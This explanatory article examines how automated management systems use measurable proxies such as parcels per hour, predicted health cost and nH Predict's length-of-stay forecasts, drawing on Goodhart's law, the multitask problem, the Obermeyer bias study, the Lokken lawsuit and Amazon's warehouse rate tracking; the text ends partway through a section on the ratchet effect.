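# How automated management systems choose and optimise measurable proxy objectives

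## What automated management is, and why it needs a measurable stand-in

An automated management system is software that does part of a manager's job. It may assign tasks, set the pace of work, monitor whether people keep to it, score their performance, calculate their pay, or decide who gets a scarce resource such as a place on a health programme. It doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. A rule that offers next week's shifts to whoever scored highest last week is enough. A human supervisor can notice that something looks wrong and step in before she can explain what she saw, but software acts only on quantities that somebody chose and some device records. Those quantities are rarely the organisation's actual goal.

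The *goal* is what the organisation, or the people its work affects, want from an activity, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Much of what goes wrong in automated management comes from the gap between the two, and from how that gap changes once a system starts trying to increase the proxy.

Researchers usually call automated management "algorithmic management", a term Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Working with Machines*, a study of the then-new ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. It covers software that takes over managerial functions and the company rules that enforce it. They interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read driver forums and company posts. An algorithm offered each ride to a nearby driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept. A map showed drivers where prices had risen. Drivers could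 lose access to the platform if their average passenger rating or the share of ride requests they accepted fell too low. These tools let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

Ten years later the practice had spread well beyond ride-hailing. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, according to the OECD's policy brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%.

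These figures include software that merely collects data about workers, such as an electronic record of working hours, and according to a footnote in the brief, this breadth raises the totals. The breakdown by type of tool is more informative. In the four European countries, 69% of firms used tools that instruct workers and 67% used tools that monitor them, but only 35% used tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. The United States was the exception, with adoption averaging 90% for every type of tool, and more than three-quarters of managers there reported ten or more of the 15 tools on the OECD's list.

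### From goal to target at a packing station

At a warehouse packing station, a packer chooses a box for each tray of goods, pads the contents, tapes and labels the parcel, and scans it onto a conveyor belt. The firm wants customers to receive the right goods, undamaged and on time, at a cost it can afford. The packer wants this too, and also wants to avoid hurting their back. No instrument at the station measures this overall goal.

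The scanner records a time and a login for every parcel, so the firm uses parcels per hour as its proxy. It then sets a *target* (a level of the proxy that someone must reach) of, say, 80 parcels an hour, or one every 45 seconds. It pays a bonus for any week above the target and gives a warning after three weeks below it, so a number that was only a record now affects what people do.

The packer then optimises for parcels per hour, and the software may too. Suppose one order in eight contains glass, and proper padding adds 20 seconds to it. A packer who can just manage 80 orders an hour without the padding manages about 76 with it, and loses the bonus. If the software also decides which orders go to which station, it has an *objective function*, a formula whose value it tries to make as large (or as small) as possible. With parcels per hour in the formula, it will tend to send single-item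 orders through first and leave the awkward ones waiting, though no programmer asked for that. The hourly count improves, but glasses that broke because they weren't padded come back a week later as returns in another department's records.

This is *divergence*, where the proxy improves but results on the actual goal stay the same or get worse. The choice of proxy may not be the only cause, since the target can also be too high. If the target were 70 parcels an hour, the same packer would have time to pad every glass, and parcels per hour might be a good enough proxy for the firm.

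### Why one number wins over another

Breakages are closer to the goal than scans are, but the firm had practical reasons to use scans that had nothing to do with how well they track the goal. Scans were already in the data, and they arrive every few seconds, whereas a returned parcel takes days. Each scan belongs to one login, while a broken glass might be the fault of the packer, the carrier or the manufacturer. Counting scans also costs almost nothing. Finally, the firm can write "80 parcels an hour" into a contract or a line of code without argument about its meaning, which it couldn't do with "pack carefully".

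The management scholar Steven Kerr made much the same diagnosis in 1975, long before the software existed. In the updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), he blamed a fascination with "objective" criteria and an overemphasis on behaviour that is easy to see. He described an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This count missed most overpayments, because patients who received too much mostly kept quiet. A separate standard for the share of claims paid within two days discouraged clerks from writing to the doctor to clear up doubtful cases. New staff soon learned to pay when in doubt.

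Automated systems make the same temptation stronger, because they generate such numbers as a by-product of running. The acceptance rate that Lee and colleagues describe is the number of rides a driver accepted divided by the number the app sent. It is useful because more acceptances mean that more passengers get a ride. But every refusal lowers the rate equally, whether the reason is laziness or safety. Some women drivers, for example, turned down male passengers without a profile picture at night to protect themselves, and their rates fell. Drivers who emailed the company to explain often got no reply.

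Market pressure can also influence the choice of proxy, because a firm that risks losing customers or capital to rivals has reason to favour whatever measure its market rewards.

Some gaps between a proxy and a stated goal may be deliberate, however. Kerr lists hypocrisy among his causes, because the people who set the rewards sometimes get just the behaviour they wanted, whatever they claim in public. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while voicing hope for the other can be a sensible way to do it. The warehouse may have added up the cost of broken glass and decided that speed was worth it. An outsider can call the proxy harmful to customers or packers without knowing what the firm would have chosen had it seen the full result, but needs some evidence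 of that choice to call the proxy a mistake.

### The multitask problem

Kerr's article also describes how universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, which are easier to document and carry more weight with other employers. Because their hours are limited, even honest professors move time from students to research. This is the multitask problem, in which rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured parts.

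Suppose a packer divides 10 units of effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, and the result is worth √s + √c to the firm. The square roots represent diminishing returns, meaning that the first unit of either kind of effort adds more value than the tenth. An even split is therefore best, and is worth about 4.5. But the firm can measure only √s, so it bases a bonus on that alone. A packer who responds only to the bonus puts all 10 units into speed, which reduces the value to about 3.2.

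| Effort on speed and care | Measured output, √s | Unmeasured care, √c | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

The bonus raises measured output by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but lowers value by 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16. A manager who sees only the output column would call the bonus a success. In the middle row, moving one unit of effort from speed back to care lowers measured output by about 5% and recovers nearly two-thirds of the lost value.

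The example slightly understates the case for bonuses, because it fixes total effort at 10, and firms usually pay bonuses to get more effort. If the packer puts all effort into speed, value returns to 4.47 only when *s* reaches 20. The bonus would have to double the packer's effort just to make up the lost value, before counting the cost of the bonus itself.

Two economists gave the problem its standard form. In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost C. The firm gains a benefit B from the effort but sees only a noisy reading of some of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus rate on each reading. Suppose that it can measure task 1 and not task 2, and that it wants some of both. The best bonus rate for task 1 is then proportional to

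B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the firm gains from a little more of each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. The bonus therefore rises with the value of the extra speed and falls with the value of the care given up to achieve it. If speed and care compete for the same attention, the bonus should be smaller, and it can even be negative. If they help each other (a tidy bench may make a packer both quicker and more careful), the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than speed alone would justify. Much of the disagreement over performance pay in a given job is in effect about the sign and size of that ratio, which the firm usually does not know.

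Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to her. All the builder's effort comes from one pool. Under those conditions the best contract pays a fixed sum and contains no bonus for punctuality at all, even if the builder does not mind risk. Any positive bonus, however small, sends the whole pool to the measured task. The precision of the measurement makes no difference, so a perfect clock would not rescue the bonus. (The packing example is milder, since a carelessly packed parcel still has some value.)

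The result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's stated assumption that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. If packers did only what earned them extra pay, a flat wage would produce neither speed nor care. The article's field evidence fits the theory but doesn't directly test that assumption. For example, burger chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, but salaried managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Under the theory, this is because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so have their own reasons to look after it. A salaried manager offered a sales bonus would neglect that value to increase sales.

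Under the model, a firm also has remedies other than dropping the bonus. It can monitor quality alongside quantity, as manufacturers who pay by the piece often do. It can also give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For example, one packer could fill ordinary boxes against a target while a colleague on a flat wage handles the glass.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

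Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure under pressure of any sort, not just the bonuses that shape effort in the multitask problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin's reformulation and Marilyn Strathern's popularisation. This wording overstates the case, since the same paper proves that under some conditions the goal keeps rising even as the proxy becomes less informative about it. A safer version is that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or systems have to pursue the measure.

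"Tends to stop tracking" covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when nobody behaves badly. Every measure captures some noise along with the goal, so selecting for a high score always selects partly for luck. Suppose a warehouse promotes the packers with the highest counts in one week, and the luck of getting easy orders accounts for half the variation between packers. Those who finished ten parcels an hour above average that week will then have true rates averaging only about five above it.

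*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Among packers who handle between 60 and 85 parcels an hour, the faster ones may also be more skilled and make fewer mistakes. If a firm sees this pattern in its records and sets a target of 120, it has no records to show that the pattern holds at that speed. The only packers who reach 120 may be those who have stopped checking what goes in the box.

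In the *causal* variant, the people in charge improve the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a warehouse manager notices that stations with tidy benches send out fewer damaged parcels, because careful packers also keep their benches tidy. The manager starts scoring tidiness, then sends a cleaner round every evening. Every bench now gets full marks, but just as many parcels arrive damaged as before.

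*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with aims of their own. A packer paid by the parcel can send an order for two books in two boxes, which doubles the parcel count but makes the firm pay postage twice. This is *gaming*, raising the proxy by acts that do nothing for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption. The multitask problem seems closest to this variant, although a packer who skips the padding to meet her target has deceived nobody.

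Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together and that their categories do not match what Goodhart had in mind. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. Statistics can deal with much of the regressional kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of goal-directed systems, calls it the easiest to beat, since an evaluator can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting does not help against the two-box trick, so someone has to look at the parcels. A trial at a few stations would have exposed the problem with the tidy benches. The extremal kind is the hardest to predict, because behaviour can change sharply after everything has looked fine. A cap on the target is crude, but it keeps the system inside the range that the firm has data for.

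### When managers take the measure for the goal

So far, the manager in these examples has known what she wanted but lacked a way to measure it. Accounting researchers have also studied managers who forget what they wanted. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes *surrogation*, in which managers lose sight of what a measure represents and act as though the measure were the thing itself. For example, a firm that sets out to please its customers and measures its progress with a satisfaction survey ends up with managers who aim for a high survey score.

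Surrogation differs from gaming in that a manager who surrogates believes she is serving the customer, while a packer who games a measure by sending two books in two boxes knows that the customer gains nothing. Earlier research found that tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but pay may not be necessary. *Surrogation*, an experimental study of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to produce it in managers with no money at stake. The proposed explanation is that treating the number as the goal takes less thought than keeping the two separate.

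Experimenters have also found ways to reduce surrogation. In two experiments in *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim. In the 2013 study, managers surrogated less when they had taken part in choosing the strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports a similar benefit from flexible measurement systems, at least where the business environment changes quickly. Some of these methods have been used in practice. After a fraud by its staff, the American bank Wells Fargo replaced its emphasis on a single standard with a range of customer measures, according to NC State's *Preventing metrics from replacing your strategy*. However, all of the evidence on causes comes from experiments, which can show that surrogation happens and what affects it, but not how common it is in working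 firms.

The finding matters for automated management because the software at the packing station records only a count of parcels. Any knowledge of the goal lies with the people around it, who might notice the returns piling up and ask whether 80 an hour was a good idea. If months of looking at the count have taught them to regard it as the goal, the firm has lost its main way of catching the error. Involving them in choosing the measure looks like an inexpensive precaution, though nobody in these studies tried it with automated systems.

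### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of measurement argue that human judgement is unreliable. Two supervisors can disagree about the same packer, and one supervisor can judge differently from day to day or go easy on people he likes. Rewards can also influence experts. Kerr describes Broward County in Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists assessed whether elderly and disabled people could manage their own affairs, and earned $325 for a finding of incapacity but $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Families may bring only the clearest cases to court, so these figures don't prove that the fee influenced the judgements. Still, the example makes it hard to treat professional judgement as a neutral standard against which proxies fall short.

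In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that algorithmic management had improved the quality of their decisions, which they credited to better information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. The OECD suggests that workers may also benefit from more consistent and objective treatment. Managers in the United States commonly believed that the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase. These are the opinions of managers who use the software, and the survey did not ask the workers managed with it, so the results are weak evidence that proxies are better than human judgement.

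The drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had mixed views of the rating system. It gave passengers a sense of security and encouraged drivers to be courteous; one kept a tray of sweets in the car. But drivers complained that passengers marked them down for traffic jams, surge prices and faulty navigation. One contrasted being judged by random strangers with being judged by people who knew him, as he was in his other work.

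The better argument for a proxy may be that other people can inspect it. A packer can check a count of her parcels and dispute it, an auditor can recalculate it, and a court can read the formula. None of them can do that with a supervisor's impression. But this works only if the firm discloses the formula and people can understand it, and 27% of managers in the OECD survey reported trouble following the logic of their tools' decisions. Disclosure can also help workers get around the formula. One driver in the ride-hailing study had learned that the longer he waited, the wider the area from which Lyft sent him requests, so he avoided distant passengers by switching the app off and on again at traffic lights.

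## Health programmes: predicted cost as the measure of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had a chance outsiders seldom get, to inspect a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They traced the gap to the developers' decision to train the algorithm to predict which patients would cost the most, when the aim was to find those with the greatest medical needs.

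"High-risk care management" programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems ration them. By industry estimates, risk-prediction tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. In the health system the researchers studied, the software automatically put forward any patient above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. Doctors of patients above the 55th percentile received background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

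### Why the developers chose cost

Ideally, a health system would give places in a programme to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because nobody can see how the same patient fares both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need. The quantity that a model learns to predict is its *label*, and here the label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

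Like other proxies, cost was convenient, because insurers already record it for every member. They have no such record of sickness, which takes many forms and has no single scale. An illness appears in their data only after the patient has seen a doctor and the doctor has entered a diagnosis.

Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice. Sicker people tend to cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The rest of the field had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who predicted something else would have risked a worse result.

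Care management works mainly by preventing the medical crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that aimed only to save money would therefore need to know which costs it could avoid, and total cost is a poor guide to that.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital. All were insured, mostly through commercial plans. For each patient and year, the researchers had the algorithm's score, its input data, and the patient's later outcomes, including diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

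Their main test was one of *calibration*. If a score means the same thing for both groups, then Black and White patients with the same score should on average have the same outcome. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

An auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found little wrong with it, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

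The algorithm failed the test when Y was health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Counting diagnoses could understate illness in people who see doctors less often, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a difference in mortality of about 30%.

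Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. This gap is not visible in the overall averages, where Black patients cost more ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more illnesses to treat.

Suppose, to simplify, that each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly bill, and that a Black patient's bill is $1,800 lower than that of an equally ill White patient. A White patient with four illnesses then costs $8,000, and a Black patient with four costs $6,200. An algorithm that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the White patient higher, and the Black patient would need almost five illnesses to rank equally. More data or a more powerful model would not help, because the predictions are already correct. Hiding patients'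 race from the algorithm, which the developers had already done, would not help either.

Discounting high scores, the remedy for Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law, would not help. The error was in one direction for one group of patients, and discounting everyone's score equally would not change how the patients ranked.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients, even with insurance, may struggle to find transport, get time off work or arrange child care. Race can also affect treatment directly, through discrimination or mistrust. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits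 and dialysis.

To estimate the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients whom the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, a check of representation alone would have found them overrepresented under the original algorithm and missed the disparity, which appears only when the comparison accounts for illness.

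The 46.5% is best read as a benchmark, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to an algorithm in advance. The best working alternative the researchers built reached a much lower figure.

### Three labels compared

The researchers built three such alternatives, training each on the same two-thirds of their data, with race excluded, and testing it on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

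| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress how similarly the models performed, given that the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. This slightly overstates the similarity, because switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions reduces the total cost captured by more than a quarter. But the programme can reduce only avoidable cost, and the two labels capture almost the same share of that, 18.7% for total cost and 18.2% for chronic conditions. Choosing patients by illness would therefore have given up very little of the potential savings.

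Doctors had the final say on most enrolments and had contextual information about each patient, so in principle they could have corrected the scores. Their decisions made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

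The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

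The fix required people who knew why the cost of a patient's care might not reflect how ill they were, but no new statistical technique. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose that developers diagram the causes of such mismatches before they build a model, including causes missing from their data, such as access to care. They concede that many causal diagrams can fit the same data, so developers still need expert knowledge.

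The 84% comes from a test on existing records. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer only hoped to use better labels in a future version, so the figure does not show that any patient gained a place.

### Length of stay as a measure of recovery

Obermeyer later raised a similar objection to another measure, the number of days patients spend in a nursing home. He was commenting on nH Predict, an algorithm that forecasts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the algorithm's owner, NaviHealth, in 2020. It uses nH Predict in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are a private, taxpayer-funded alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people.

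Ross and Herman (2023) give the fullest account of the tool in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their reporting for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. It estimated a 17-day stay for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

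The forecast addressed a real problem. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and had sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm had helped them understand what a patient was likely to need.

But a patient may need a longer or shorter stay than similar patients had. Obermeyer pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because their money or insurance runs out, or stay because their home has stairs and they have no family to help. An algorithm trained on those stays learns the inequalities behind them, much as the cost model did. Its forecast is also an average, so patients who are sicker than average tend to need longer stays than it predicts. NaviHealth could not point Ross and Herman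 to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

### When the forecast became a target

A forecast with these faults can still be useful as a rough guide, but NaviHealth judged staff against it, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

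The company applied the target to each case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed eight extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of seven days early for the case manager to meet the target. The 2023 document also counted "short stays", which include those of patients who soon go back to hospital. If these stays counted towards the total like any others, a patient whose condition collapsed in the first week would have improved the case manager's figures.

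Using the forecast as a target also makes it less informative. If a patient goes home on day 17 because payment stops on day 17, the records show an accurate prediction. Close agreement between forecasts and stays then shows how well staff kept to the schedule, but little about how long patients needed to stay. If NaviHealth adds such stays to its database, they will also influence later forecasts, but the company declined to tell Ross and Herman exactly what the database contains.

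Case managers could not deny care themselves. They assembled the medical records, ran the algorithm, and decided whether to press for more days or recommend a denial to one of NaviHealth's doctors. Former staff said that pressing for more days too often put their jobs at risk. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb his stairs at home after knee surgery. She said her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom.

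By these accounts, the doctors did not reliably catch mistakes either. In 2021, employees complained internally that reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or rewarding staff for doing so. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make every adverse decision and apply Medicare's coverage criteria. NaviHealth has described nH Predict as a guide that helps families and facilities plan for a patient's needs. Its spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but called it one of several measures and said that missing it only prompted supervisors to look into the reasons. She said the company did not apply the target to the care of individual patients.

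Much of this is compatible with STAT's account. A doctor can sign every denial even if a target influences which cases the doctor sees and what recommendations come with them. The documents are good evidence that the target existed and that managers tracked it each month. The evidence for its effect on patients is weaker, because it rests on individual cases and a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. It does not show how many people lost care they needed.

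Federal rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical need from the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. This restricts the grounds for a denial but not how an insurer may score the staff who prepare the case.

### The Lokken lawsuit

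On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its story about the targets, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, which Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises, the insurer declared him fit to go home after two and a half weeks of therapy, although his therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. He stayed in the nursing home for another year, until his death, at a cost of about $150,000.

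The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This widely repeated figure is the share of challenged denials that reviewers reversed, and the plaintiffs estimate that only 0.2% of patients appeal. By those figures, of every 10,000 patients denied, 20 appeal and 18 win. The 18 wins suggest that something is wrong, but little can be inferred from them about the other 9,980 patients, because those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and many others may be too ill to try.

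In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let the case continue over whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients. The surviving claims concern the insurer's promises about how it would make coverage decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs may therefore not need to prove that the forecasts were inaccurate if they can show that the forecasts did work that the contracts assigned to people.

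UnitedHealth's files may help settle that. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, Albarazi (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying NaviHealth, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs contend that the unlawful use of nH Predict made members overpay for their insurance. UnitedHealth wanted to add the filed-rate defence, a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices on file with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it was too late, but the court allowed the addition on 1 September. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which admits that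 the company did not cover Lokken's care after the denial but rejects nearly all of the substantive allegations.

No court has yet ruled on whether the algorithm decided anyone's coverage or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and requires the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at the September hearing the judge gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

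## Amazon warehouses: work rate and idle time

Amazon checks warehouse workers throughout each shift using their scans of the items they handle, whereas NaviHealth's supervisors checked staff against a forecast every month. Some Amazon workers can see their own figures on a screen as they work.

Most of what outsiders know about the American system comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The staff worked for the chairman, Bernie Sanders, and wrote the report as a case against Amazon. Their 135 interviews were with workers who had chosen to talk, so they are better evidence of what can happen in these warehouses than of how often it happens. Amazon's internal documents are stronger evidence, but the company supplied only 285 in eighteen months, and nearly half were training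 materials for first-aid staff.

### What the scans measure

Amazon tracks three measures of a worker's pace. The *rate* is the number of items a worker handles per hour. *Takt time* is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. Amazon records *unknown idle time* when a worker is logged off a workstation for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. More than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift counts as *time off task*.

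In warehouses where robots bring the shelves to workers, staff reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods away and 450 for picking them out. Those who feed small packages into a heat-sealing machine reported an expected rate of 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over his whole shift, including time spent stretching, in the toilet or waiting for a machine to work again. That meant 277 scans an hour. If he stopped for five minutes, he had to fit the same 277 scans into the other 55, with an average gap of just under 12 seconds.

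The measures also treat easy and hard orders alike. A former packer near St Louis had a card that allowed her 37 seconds to build, fill, close and label a box, whether it held one item or thirty. She was expected to pack 80 boxes an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which left eight seconds per box for anything not on the card.

The scans do not record how workers lift boxes. Workers said they skipped the ladder or lifted heavy items without help to keep up their rate, as the multitask problem would predict.

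### How a slow week becomes a warning

Amazon denies that it has quotas. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress it wrote of "target performance expectations", and by June 2024 it claimed to have no "fixed quotas". But committee staff who toured a warehouse in Maryland saw timers that restarted with every scan and a whiteboard with the rates for particular jobs. The rates do vary by site, job and season. An internal spreadsheet that refers to more than 60 warehouses compares each day's figures with goals from Amazon's corporate systems, but Amazon told the committee very little about how it sets those goals.

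Each week, Amazon compares workers' rates with those of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says very few people lose their jobs this way. The process covers entry-level staff with at least 160 hours at the company who have spent at least five hours on the job in question that week.

The scheme has a penalty but no matching bonus, so it mainly puts pressure on people near the bottom. To reach the rest, Amazon runs games at many workstations in which players advance by working faster, with leader boards that can include other warehouses. In at least several facilities, junior managers must also find and coach the slowest workers during each shift. One junior manager said her bosses judged her by the results.

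Employees also receive warnings for idle time. In December 2023, an employee at a million-square-foot warehouse in DuPont, Washington, accumulated 48 minutes of idle time in one morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back. The other 34 led to a written warning, which noted that the toilet had been open. The software correctly recorded that he wasn't scanning but could not record why. His manager had the authority to supply the reason, but applied the measure almost as strictly as the software did.

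### The ratchet effect

In the textbook version of the ratchet effect, a manager raises a worker's target after the worker beats it, so workers learn to hold back. One worker told the committee that once managers got the rate they asked for, they pushed people to beat their best number. This fits the textbook version, but it is a single account, and nothing Amazon disclosed shows a formula that raises expected rates when workers exceed them.

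The weekly comparison can produce a ratchet without any such formula. Suppose 20 pickers work at 200, 210, 220 items an hour and so on up to 390. Each week the slowest one, who makes up the bottom 5%, gets a warning and speeds up by 15 items an hour. In the first week that is the picker at 200, who rises to 215. The next warning goes to the picker at 210, who has not slowed down at all. Over six weeks, the rate that earns a warning rises like this:

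| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest picker's rate (items an hour) | 200 | 210 | 215 | 220 | 225 | 230 |

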